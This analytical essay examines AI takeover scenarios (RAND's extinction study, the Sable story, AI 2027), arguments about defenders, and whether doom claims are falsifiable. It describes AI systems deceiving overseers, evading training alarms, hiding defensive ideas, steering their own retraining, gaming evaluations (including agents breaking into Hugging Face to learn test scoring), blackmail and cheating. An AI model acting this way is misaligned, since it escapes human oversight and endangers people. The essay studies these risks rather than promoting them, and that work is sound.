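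Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to find and kill survivors in isolated communities after the pandemic had begun to shut down the infrastructure it relied on. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the researchers could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

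The third danger was deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. The researchers described this as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this, since humans could in principle do it without AI.

On any of the three routes, the AI would need to meet four requirements:

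- It would have to have human extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid discovery.
- It would have to keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of these four would fail, but that someone might build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

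### What the three routes can and cannot bound

RAND's hypothesis was about scenarios that people can describe, so testing it tests human authors as much as AI. Finding a scenario that would work gives a lower bound on what AI could do, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because it shows that three people could not think of one. Vermeer concludes that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone. The study supports this for the three routes it examined, but provides much less evidence about AI in general.

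The finding about nuclear weapons is stronger than that. The researchers assumed the AI could launch every warhead and asked how much damage the warheads could do, so the result doesn't depend on whether they could imagine a clever attack. A superintelligence would face the same limited stockpile and the same thinly spread population, so the argument also puts an upper bound on its chances, as long as it uses only those weapons. Arguments of this kind will rule out whole families of plans more successfully than looking for flaws in one plan after another.

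The qualification about using only those weapons is serious. The researchers observed that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together", and that a weapon which left survivors could be enough if something else killed them. Three routes that would each fall short alone can succeed in combination. The lower bound leaves this out if an author lists the routes separately and takes the highest figure, because the combination is a fourth plan with its own chance of success.

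The analysis also leaves out any routes that nobody on the team thought of. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objects that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to their three fields, and that they were in effect trying to predict the plans of something far cleverer than themselves. The objection is justified against any general conclusion that humanity is safe. It doesn't affect the positive finding about industrial gases, because a danger that people have correctly described remains even if a superintelligence might have a better idea. One commenter thought that RAND's critics should at least offer their own strategy as a counterexample, which is a reasonable request to anyone who wants to raise the bound.

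The Observatory also objects that RAND should have assessed takeover rather than extinction, since conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control could arrange extinction later. The Dutch example is weak evidence about AI, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and able to occupy it, but the objection is logically sound. An AI that killed everyone and kept running would control the world, so its best chance of gaining control is at least as high as its best chance of killing everyone and continuing to run. RAND's low estimates for extinction are therefore compatible with a much higher chance of takeover.

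Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These measures would make the routes RAND studied less likely to work, whoever tried them, and so lower the bound those routes provide. They would reduce a superintelligence's best chance only if its best plan depended on one of those routes. Governments cannot close a route nobody has thought of, but they may be able to remove something many such routes would need, such as unsupervised access to factories or time to work unobserved.

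## How written stories depart from a real strategy

A takeover story gives a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if the plan in it would work. In fiction, any plan works if the author wants it to, so a story can make a takeover look easier than it would be. A story can also make the AI look slower or less inventive than a real superintelligence, because readers must be able to follow the plot.

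### Writing a character cleverer than its author

Campbell told Vinge that nobody could write about a superhuman mind, but novelists can partly get around the problem. The simplest way is to take longer than the character does. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This works well for a mind that is only fast, but Niven still thought superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write, because extra months don't help an author who would never have had the idea.

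Authors don't have time to work out everything a fast-thinking AI character would think. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an invented company called Galvanic runs an AI called Sable on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to how a video retelling changed the plot, quotes the book's figures. Sable thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words, and gets through more than a trillion of them. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think that much. If Yudkowsky and Soares had each spent a year planning those sixteen hours, they would have had only two years of thinking between them, so they could tell readers how much Sable thought but not most of what it thought.

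Authors can also choose which safeguards their AI faces. Someone who has thought of a clever way past one safeguard can put that safeguard in the story, while a real AI would have to deal with whatever its makers had installed. Galvanic uses half a dozen clever techniques, all of which worked on earlier models, to train its AIs not to escape. As Sable learns, its thoughts drift into something like a new language, and the technique that should have raised an alarm fails. Real engineers might have used an alarm that the drift did not affect.

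Writers can also give a character abilities before the plot requires them. Sable starts with a long-term memory, a private language of numbers and a "parallel scaling law", by which it thinks better the more machines it runs on. The book compares this to 200,000 brains sharing memories, rather than 200,000 people talking. AI in Context's retelling leaves out the private language and the parallel scaling. Its version of Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies, much like existing AI systems. The retelling shows that the story can be told without those inventions, but it is not evidence that the simpler Sable would succeed, because its writers also chose the ending.

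Most usefully, an author can declare that a good idea works. Yudkowsky points out in his posts on writing intelligent characters that the gap between an idea that seems great and one that works is much wider in real life than in fiction. A novelist could simply write that Moriarty's team got a clear picture of a diamond surface, but the real team tried for ten months and failed.

Finally, the author can keep the brilliant thinking offstage, as Vinge advised. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproven when the book came out, but chose not to because a proof would attract attention. They could write this without knowing a proof. Vinge went further in his *Zones of Thought* novels, where the highest possible intelligence falls toward the centre of the galaxy, so he could set scenes in places where superhuman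 minds cannot exist.

Classics of Science Fiction recommends enhancing familiar abilities only slightly. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, genetically engineered people need less sleep and so have more time to learn and compete. Readers easily believe in them. A takeover story could similarly use an AI that plans about as well as a good general but never sleeps and can copy itself. The story might portray that AI quite accurately, but readers would learn little from it about a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans.

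These devices affect the lower bound differently. Spending months on a plan can improve it, but when a writer chooses the obstacle, gives the character the means to overcome it and declares that it works, the plan can look certain to succeed without being any more likely to.

### More authors, live opponents and AI models

A team can correct some of these distortions. Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They did not aim for a particular ending, which matters because an author who has already decided that the AI will win may cut anything that would have stopped it. Outside experts also commented on the scenario and could point out mistakes the team had missed. A larger team helps less with plans that are hard to find.

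Even a group of authors writes both sides of a story's conflict, but in a game someone else can play the defender. Yudkowsky began his AI-box games in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer and exchanged typed messages for at least two hours with a person who had agreed to keep it there. He won the first two games, then one of three more for higher stakes. Unlike a novelist, he could not write that his opponent gave in. But he did not publish the conversations, so other people cannot study his methods. His victories show that one person could talk some others into losing a game, which is a modest lower bound on what a superintelligence could do by talking. We can infer little about a superintelligence from his defeats, because it might persuade people he could not.

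The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, runs tabletop games in which people play AIs, companies and governments. A player in charge of a government may do something that the scenario's authors would never have written. But if the player in charge of the AI announces a cyberattack or a new weapon, a referee, instead of an author, has to decide whether it works, and the referee usually knows no more about untested weapons than an author does.

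A story co-written with an AI model might contain plans no human would have thought of. But the model would be less capable than a superintelligence, and the human authors would have no quick way to check its plans. A power-seeking model would also have a good reason to keep its best plan out of the story.

### Why Sable is slow

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose Sable's story because it was plausible and easy to write. They set it near the present to avoid inventing many futuristic details, not because they were confident that the danger would arrive soon. They expect the real future to be full of odd, accidental details that readers would not accept in a novel, so they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They compare the problem to describing social media, globalisation and obesity to people in 1925, most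 of whom had never driven a car or listened to the radio.

Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed Sable's spread. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the supplement, they call it an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable could easily have become superintelligent, so the plot would have skipped most of two chapters. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this entirely possible but thought readers would find it less believable.

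*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two examples to show that real events can move as fast as those in its story about Sable, a fictional AI. The world learned of the atomic bomb one morning in August 1945, and experts were still saying in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, that AI would not master human language soon. To show that real events can also be strange, the book invents a headline in which Sable's makers launch a pornographic anime companion and win a Defense Department contract while their chatbot still identifies as Adolf Hitler. It says readers would probably have rejected this headline, although something very similar had happened with xAI's chatbot Grok.

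The slow plot probably understates what a superintelligence could do. A slow takeover gives people more time to notice it, so if Sable could succeed slowly, it could probably also succeed faster. But the examples are better evidence that a superintelligence could surprise people than that it could act quickly. The atomic bomb surprised the public because the American government had kept the project secret, but the work had occupied more than 100,000 people for several years. A newly escaped AI would not start with a government's factories or power to keep secrets.

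Strange details wouldn't always help the AI, either. The Grok headline is about a chatbot that publicly embarrassed its maker, which a hidden AI would want to avoid. Sable might have lost because a cleaner unplugged the wrong machine, or because one of its human helpers boasted to a girlfriend. A novelist might leave out such an accident because it would spoil the plot. So we can't infer from "less realistic" whether the missing details would favour Sable or its opponents.

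Yudkowsky and Soares also had to decide how competent Sable's opponents would be. In short answers in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they explain that they made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", but not careful enough, partly because that is realistic. They also give realism as part of the reason Sable is the only AI of its ability in the story. These choices affect who wins more than the slow pace does. A second AI of equal ability might have exposed Sable or helped it.

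They would have liked to write ten or even a hundred stories, to show how many routes end in disaster. They suggest three other openings, including one in which AI progress stalls for years before a breakthrough, and another in which no breakthrough comes and AIs gradually take over more of the economy. They also invite unpersuaded readers to write their own stories. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align with human wishes, or unrealistically powerless. They may be right, but pessimistic authors can make the opposite mistakes, and a hundred stories by the same two people would probably share the same assumptions about how defenders behave.

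### A leap at the start of the plot

In *More Was Possible*, a review in *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objects that the story depends on one such assumption, a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from less capable than humans to far more capable. By her count, the idea gets two sentences in the book's introduction and no real defence. Collier is worried about superintelligence herself, but she thinks most researchers in the field expect more gradual progress, which would give people several chances to learn from earlier systems. Even *AI 2027*, whose view she considers fairly extreme, predicts that several competing AIs will become more power-seeking over years, with plenty of opportunities for people to catch them.

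Yudkowsky and Soares call their plot slow, while Collier complains that it is fast, but they are describing different parts of it. Sable spreads slowly after its escape, but it becomes dangerous very quickly, because Galvanic trains it with an untried method and nobody knows what abilities will result. The leap is so sudden that Galvanic never has a half-dangerous Sable to catch and study.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees because she thinks that without one, it is hard to be certain either that doom is coming or that every attempt to prevent it will fail. She seems right about certainty. Her objection also matters for the story as a lower bound, because Sable would have been less likely to succeed if it had gone through a stage when it was clumsy enough to be caught. The AI in Context retelling brings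 Sable closer to existing AI systems, which answers the complaint about exotic technology, but it doesn't show that Galvanic would have missed the warning signs.

Other reviewers were less concerned about the details. According to Collier, Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers, although he disagreed with parts of it and was much less certain of its main premise. *Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees with her that details matter but calls her review disappointing. It argues that Alexander and another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, did better at discussing disagreements without losing sight of the main argument. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, in which the takeover goes quite differently from the one in Sable's story. The leap matters less to readers who take Sable's story as an illustration than to those who take it as a lower bound.

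### Defenders with technology of their own

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized *AI 2027* for its passive defenders. He concentrated on the darker ending, in which an AI called Consensus-1 secretly releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in 2030, sets them all off at once and hunts down the survivors with drones. He set aside whether superintelligence would arrive so soon or turn against people. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point.

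Buterin's main objection is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that people with such technology could also protect themselves against disease. If the leading AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI could put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

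He illustrates this with arithmetic. Suppose cleaner indoor air cuts the transmission of an airborne disease to a quarter. Immediate testing, so infected people know to stay home, cuts what remains to a third, and stronger immune systems divide it by another 1.5. Together these measures reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 leaves at most one new case per patient, so outbreaks would tend to die out.

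These figures are guesses, as Buterin's rough range of ten- to twentyfold shows, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well when the others are in place. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles, or need to spread less if the attacker released it in many cities at once. Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

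Buterin's defences also have to survive other kinds of attack. Local authorities, rather than Consensus-1, would have to control physical security, and Consensus-1 must not be able to switch off every defence by hacking or persuade everybody that defences are unnecessary. Buterin is optimistic about stopping hacking, because software developers could use the same powerful AIs to find flaws in their programs before releasing them, though he admits that most computer security experts are less optimistic. He also wants people to have their own AI assistants, which would warn them when another AI was trying to manipulate them.

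Kokotajlo concedes part of this. He suspects that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, perhaps a messy war instead of a single decisive strike. He says the authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. But he denies that the second-best AI would save humans. In his scenario, by 2029 a few companies have bought, partnered with or crushed their rivals, and their misaligned AIs are working together. These AIs develop nearly all the new medicine and would quietly avoid developing anything that could stop them.

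This is a good answer if power becomes so concentrated, but Buterin's case is much better if it doesn't. They also disagree about how close a friendly rival would have to be to the leading AI. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, a commenter, thinks six months might not matter much, because building factories and weapons takes years.

Davidson also suggests a way to catch an AI that is holding back. Its owners could ask it for the fifty most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for fifty of their own. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the owners would have some reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubts that the owners would agree on what the omission meant, since experts often disagree about which projects are best. The check also works only for ideas that the experts can think of, so an AI could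 still hide a defence that no human would find.

Another commenter, abramdemski, answers Buterin with the authorship argument that a superintelligence's method of attack would probably be better than any that people can suggest. This is a reasonable reply to someone who finds a flaw in the biological plan and declares humanity safe. But Buterin's argument is partly about the defenders, and a human author cannot write the best defence that a superintelligence would find either. If a friendly superintelligence were helping people, the story would understate both sides, and nobody could tell from that which side would win. abramdemski's more useful reply is that, in the scenario, the AIs that would have to invent the defences are all allied with the attacker.

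Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version, in about five pages, in which the defenders keep the AIs from taking over. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems, because nobody would be able to build the tools to defend against persuasion before 2028, and by then the leading company and its AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. Writing such a story is a sensible way to test whether a defence is coherent, but it lets the defender's author use the same devices as the attacker's author, such as declaring that an air filter works.

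Stories can leave out practical obstacles as well as opposition. *AI 2027* has AIs taking over much office work in a short time. A reader commenting on Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario, objects that real jobs are full of tedious obstacles that AI shows no sign of overcoming. The reader also thinks the authors badly underestimate public anger, and that voters who had lost their jobs would soon demand that the government shut down the AI companies. The blog's author makes a similar point about the difficulty of using AI at work, and Lifland replies by pointing to AI companies' extraordinary revenue growth. That growth is good evidence that many businesses are managing to use AI, but it doesn't show how voters would react to mass unemployment.

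### Checking *AI 2027* against events

Readers cannot yet check the takeover in *AI 2027* against real events, but several people have checked the dated predictions in its earlier chapters.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in October that the scenario's predictions for August had come true about a month late. In the scenario, AI agents scored 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. A real system scored 70 per cent on 3 October, although on a revised version of the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, the prediction was 85 per cent, and the best score at the end of September was 82 per cent. Commenters replied that this score came from letting the AI make many attempts at each problem. One calculated that, even counting that score, progress on the test was a third slower than predicted.

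The scenario's authors graded themselves more severely. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Some of their comparisons show how uneven the results were:

| Predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
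| The leading company has yearly revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI was worth this much in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |

The 65 per cent depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by subject, would have given 75 per cent. They rejected this method because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which would have counted for too much. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, though they admitted that some had been easy.

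By August 2026, events were matching the scenario more closely. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They considered the chapter on early 2026, which is about AI taking over programming, very accurate. The chapter on the middle of the year was less accurate. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and give them priority for computing power, but there was no sign of this. The leading American companies were also less secure against hackers than the scenario predicted.

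Outsiders have reached broadly similar results. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, followed 53 predictions for a year. By April 2026, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track and 4 were behind. Another 13 were only beginning to show evidence, and 9 were not yet testable. So 27 of the 53 (51 per cent) were on track or better. Leaving out the 22 predictions without a clear verdict raises this to 27 of 31 (87 per cent). Either figure could mislead if quoted alone.

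The tracker's author noticed that risks were arriving earlier than the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. *AI 2027* has an AI becoming a formidable hacker in early 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a similar level about a year sooner, finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws, even though most AI abilities were developing more slowly than the story predicted.

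Looser predictions are harder to score. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), whose author had contributed to the scenario's forecasts, lists several striking resemblances between the scenario and real events. In one example, the scenario has the authorities sideline people inside the leading AI company who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the American defence secretary instead labelled a whole company, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the government's terms, and a judge later blocked the move. The author sees the same political logic in both, which is fair, but under strict scoring the prediction would be wrong. The author also admits that a story's accuracy is hard to measure.

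*AI 2027* may move fast partly because of how it was written. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match human abilities in general, but thought it would probably happen later. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, readers explained that a story made of the most likely steps tends to run too fast because a step can take far longer than expected, but can never save more than its expected time. Delays therefore usually outweigh the time saved on quick steps.

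Such a story also contains too few surprises. One reader illustrates this with a picture in which every dot has a 51 per cent chance of being black. The most likely single picture is completely black, but nearly every picture produced this way is almost half white. Real history likewise contains many unlikely events, but an author who always picks the most likely next event would write a history with none. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had tried to avoid this by also asking whether the whole story seemed plausible.

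Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over eighteen months the public, AI experts and people with excellent records of predicting world events had all expected slower AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027* did well by comparison. Its scenario was somewhat too fast, but readers who dismissed it as fantasy and expected little to change were further from the truth.

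But a good score on the early chapters is weak support for the takeover chapters. The reader of Second Thoughts who complained about missing obstacles and public anger also describes *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things continue fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly leaps ahead, and points out that one could be true without the other. The leap depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog's author highlighted a calculation from the February grading in which progress on this measure scored only 17 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that the score was low mostly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that its contribution had since grown at about the rate they expected. If they are right, the leap may still happen, but later than in the scenario.

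### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. That is an oddly modest reason for a break-in, and we can ask whether earlier stories had anticipated it.

The stories had anticipated parts of it. In a passage of *AI 2027* about late 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo quote in their grading, an AI hides evidence that it failed a task to get better ratings. In a later chapter, quoted by FutureSearch, researchers worry that an AI could hack into servers and install copies of itself. Sable knows that Galvanic's grading of its answers will determine how the company retrains it, so it works particular thoughts into its solutions to make future versions think them more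 often.

In these passages, though, the AIs that break into computers do so to survive, spread or protect other long-term goals, and the AI that wants better ratings only hides its failures. The July agents broke into another company's computers over a test score. A writer could have combined elements of *AI 2027* into that plot, but a test score would have seemed a strange motive for the climax of a thriller.

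The motive was also fairly familiar, much like a student's wish to see an exam's marking scheme in advance. Collier had remarked in 2025 that when AIs acted against people's interests, their motives had so far been easy to understand.

The July agents were not superintelligent, so the comparison with takeover stories is indirect. A superintelligence might want something different, and even an author who guessed its motive correctly could be wrong about its plan. But knowing the agents' motive would have helped people prepare for the July attack. A security team that had read only about AIs trying to copy themselves might have guarded the models carefully and given little thought to where the scoring information was kept.

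## The charge that the claim cannot be tested

Suppose ten specialists, one after another, find fatal flaws in takeover stories, such as those involving mosquito drones or mail-order DNA. Each time, the stories' defender replies that a superintelligence would find a better plan, and after the tenth objection the defender is as confident as at the start.

Each reply is reasonable by itself, because a superintelligence probably could improve on any plan a human wrote. But together, the replies make the claim that a superintelligence would win look unfalsifiable.

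### Popper's risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made falsifiability famous. As a young man in Vienna, he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler to work out what separates science from other kinds of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Einstein and Newton gave different figures for how far the light of distant stars would shift as it passed the sun. When Arthur Eddington measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919, at least one of the two theories had to fail. But Popper thought that a psychoanalyst could explain anything a person did. The psychoanalyst could say that a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it was acting on a repressed desire, and that a man who jumped in to save the child had redirected the same desire towards something better.

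Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. He also insists, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The defender of the takeover story never said beforehand which observation would refute it.

Any claim that something exists has difficulty meeting Popper's standard. Finding no unicorns in one field doesn't refute the claim that unicorns exist, since there might be one in the next field. The claim that a superintelligence has some winning plan takes the same form, so the failure of one story doesn't rule out a different plan that works. This is partly why the defender, who isn't necessarily being stubborn, can keep giving the same reply.

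People can rule out some existence claims by finding a general limit on what is possible. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, asks whether there might be an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen. Nobody could look everywhere for it, but atomic physics shows which elements are possible and leaves no room for another one there. RAND's argument about nuclear warheads was of this type, because it relied on the size of the stockpile rather than the failure of particular plans. A critic who found a similar limit on everything a superintelligence could do would refute the claim.

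An existence claim also becomes testable if somebody says where to look. Chemists searched in vain for element 72 until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom suggested that it would resemble zirconium. In 1923 two researchers in Copenhagen found it in zirconium ore and named it hafnium. Similarly, a critic can check the claim that "a superintelligence would find a way" only if someone makes it more specific, such as "an AI this capable could break into any bank's computers within a week."

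### Lakatos and the misbehaving planet

Imre Lakatos, who taught in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, thought good scientists often behave much like the defender. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he imagines a physicist before Einstein's time who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from this path, the physicist keeps Newton's laws and suggests that a second, unknown planet is pulling the first one aside. Astronomers spend three years building a telescope big enough to see the second planet, but they find nothing.

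The physicist now suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Another satellite finds no magnetic field. The physicist then either proposes another explanation or lets everyone forget the matter.

Lakatos told this story to show that even Newton's theory forbids nothing by itself. It predicts a planet's path only on the assumption that nothing else is interfering, and a physicist can always suppose that something is.

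The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes the account of science that Lakatos built on this. Scientists working on a shared project have a "hard core" of central claims that they refuse to give up. They surround it with a "protective belt" of side-assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. For Newton's followers, the hard core was the laws of motion and gravity, and the belt included assumptions about the number and masses of the planets. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers added a planet to the belt, calculated its position, and discovered Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, but nobody found a body that could explain it. Astronomers still kept Newton's laws until Einstein offered something better, and Lakatos thought they were right to.

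Lakatos did not think scientists may protect a theory forever. A project is progressive if its changes lead to surprising new predictions and some of these come true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures after the event. He considered Marxism degenerating. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and when it happened in Russia they found an explanation.

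In the dispute about takeover stories, the claim that a superintelligence would win belongs to the hard core, and the drones and the mail-order DNA belong to the protective belt. Lakatos's standards let a defender replace one plan with another if people can check something about the new one. His physicist kept defending his theory, but each time he calculated where the missing planet or cloud should be and asked somebody to look. The bare reply that a superintelligence would find a better plan gives people nothing to check.

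Many people who warn about superintelligence correctly predicted that AI would become very capable when most experts did not expect it. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support them against anyone who thought progress would stall. But Lakatos measured a prediction's novelty against what rivals expected, so the same discoveries do little to refute someone who also expected very capable AI and thinks that people will keep control of it.

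### Three claims and what would count against them

The charge that "the claim" cannot be tested is unclear, because defenders make at least three claims, which people could test in different ways.

| Claim | What would count against it | When people could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| No human can write down a superintelligence's strategy | A superintelligence uses a plan from a published story | Only after a takeover attempt |
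| | Weaker planners often foresee how much stronger ones will win | Now |
| A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity | A superintelligence tries to take control and fails | Only after a takeover attempt |
| | Extra intelligence stops helping in contests without fixed rules | Now, in part |
| A superintelligence would be hostile | AIs keep the goals their makers intended as they grow more capable | Now, in part |

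The claim about authorship is falsifiable even by Popper's strict standard, since a single real takeover that matched a story would refute it. The charge is that no observation could count against the claim, and this one would, even though it would come at a terrible time.

The claim about winning is also falsifiable if it means that every superintelligence would win, because one clear defeat would refute it. But a defender could reply that an AI that lost cannot have been a superintelligence. To rule out that reply, people have to define superintelligence by how well an AI thinks, as is normal in this dispute, and decide before the conflict whether a particular AI qualifies.

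Whether an AI would be hostile is a separate question, because evidence about its goals is not evidence about its chances in a conflict. A critic who shows that defenders hold one of these three claims dogmatically has not shown that they hold the other two dogmatically.

### The Mechanize essay

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, directing the charge mainly at its claim about hostility. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and published the essay on its website. The company could lose business if governments took the book's advice and stopped anyone from building superintelligence. That commercial interest is a reason to check the essay's account of the book against the book itself, but it does not make the essay's argument wrong.

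Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training methods like today's would give AIs preferences very different from human ones and practically impossible to predict. Barnett and colleagues want evidence for this theory, and ask what it implies about the AIs that people can already study. If it implies nothing about them, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence.

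The book's online supplement offers some evidence. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including an AI that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated at programming tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect such behaviour from AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and they hardly ever find one plotting to kill everyone.

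Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence. People trust the cookies because they have met many co-workers and very few poisoners, but nobody has similar experience of superintelligences. The example shows that a claim of hidden motives needs evidence, but it doesn't show how likely such motives are in a new kind of mind.

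The essay has little to do with the lower-bound reading, so someone who cites it against the authorship argument relies more on its title than on its contents. Barnett and colleagues mention the story about Sable mostly to complain that fiction takes up one of the book's three parts. They do not discuss whether a superintelligence could find a better plan than Sable's. They also compare the book's method to theology, as the philosopher John Danaher had done with an earlier case for worrying about AI.

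### Can a theory be both refuted and untestable?

Barnett and colleagues call the theory of alien drives unfalsifiable but also think the evidence counts against it, and these two complaints seem inconsistent. Norton found the same problem in a dispute about creationism. In 1999 the American National Academy of Sciences wrote that creationist claims "cannot be meaningfully tested". Creationists then challenged biologists to describe how evolution could have produced the rotating motor that some bacteria use to swim. In 2008 the Academy described a way this could have happened, and so in effect tested the claim it had called untestable.

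Barnett and colleagues can reasonably reply that the theory's most natural predictions failed and that its supporters then revised it to fit whatever happened. Popper made this complaint about Marxism, which he thought had begun as a science. Barnett and colleagues do write that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easily people would get capable language models to behave in a friendly way, and that the two have since maintained that their theory was always compatible with this.

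A LessWrong commenter who signs as S.K. answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. points out that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so even an AI with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect to see no murder plots. S.K. also offers a better example of an alien drive than blackmail. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online. This behavior is hard to explain by a human motive, but it doesn't establish that the model had a dangerous goal.

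Another reply is that AIs do not need alien drives to be dangerous. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues says that a human who became superintelligent might well cause a disaster too, out of ordinary selfishness. This is a good reason not to feel safe, but it defends a different theory from the book's. Barnett and colleagues expect the most plausible risks to be ones that AIs already show, such as flattering users or cheating to get better scores. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored fit that expectation rather well.

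Both sides agree that people can run experiments on AIs that are too weak to take over. They disagree about whether the results will still hold for stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between the two, after which any solution has to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world. If they are right, people will be able to test much of the theory before any AI can take over.

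### Evidence without refutation

Norton thinks falsifiability is the wrong standard and that people should ask how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Some bad theories are easy to falsify. In the 19th century, believers in a flat Earth drew it as a disc with the North Pole at the centre. On such a map, the southern tips of Africa and South America are much further apart than on a globe, so any sailor could test the theory. It made a risky prediction but was still crank science, because people already had overwhelming evidence against it.

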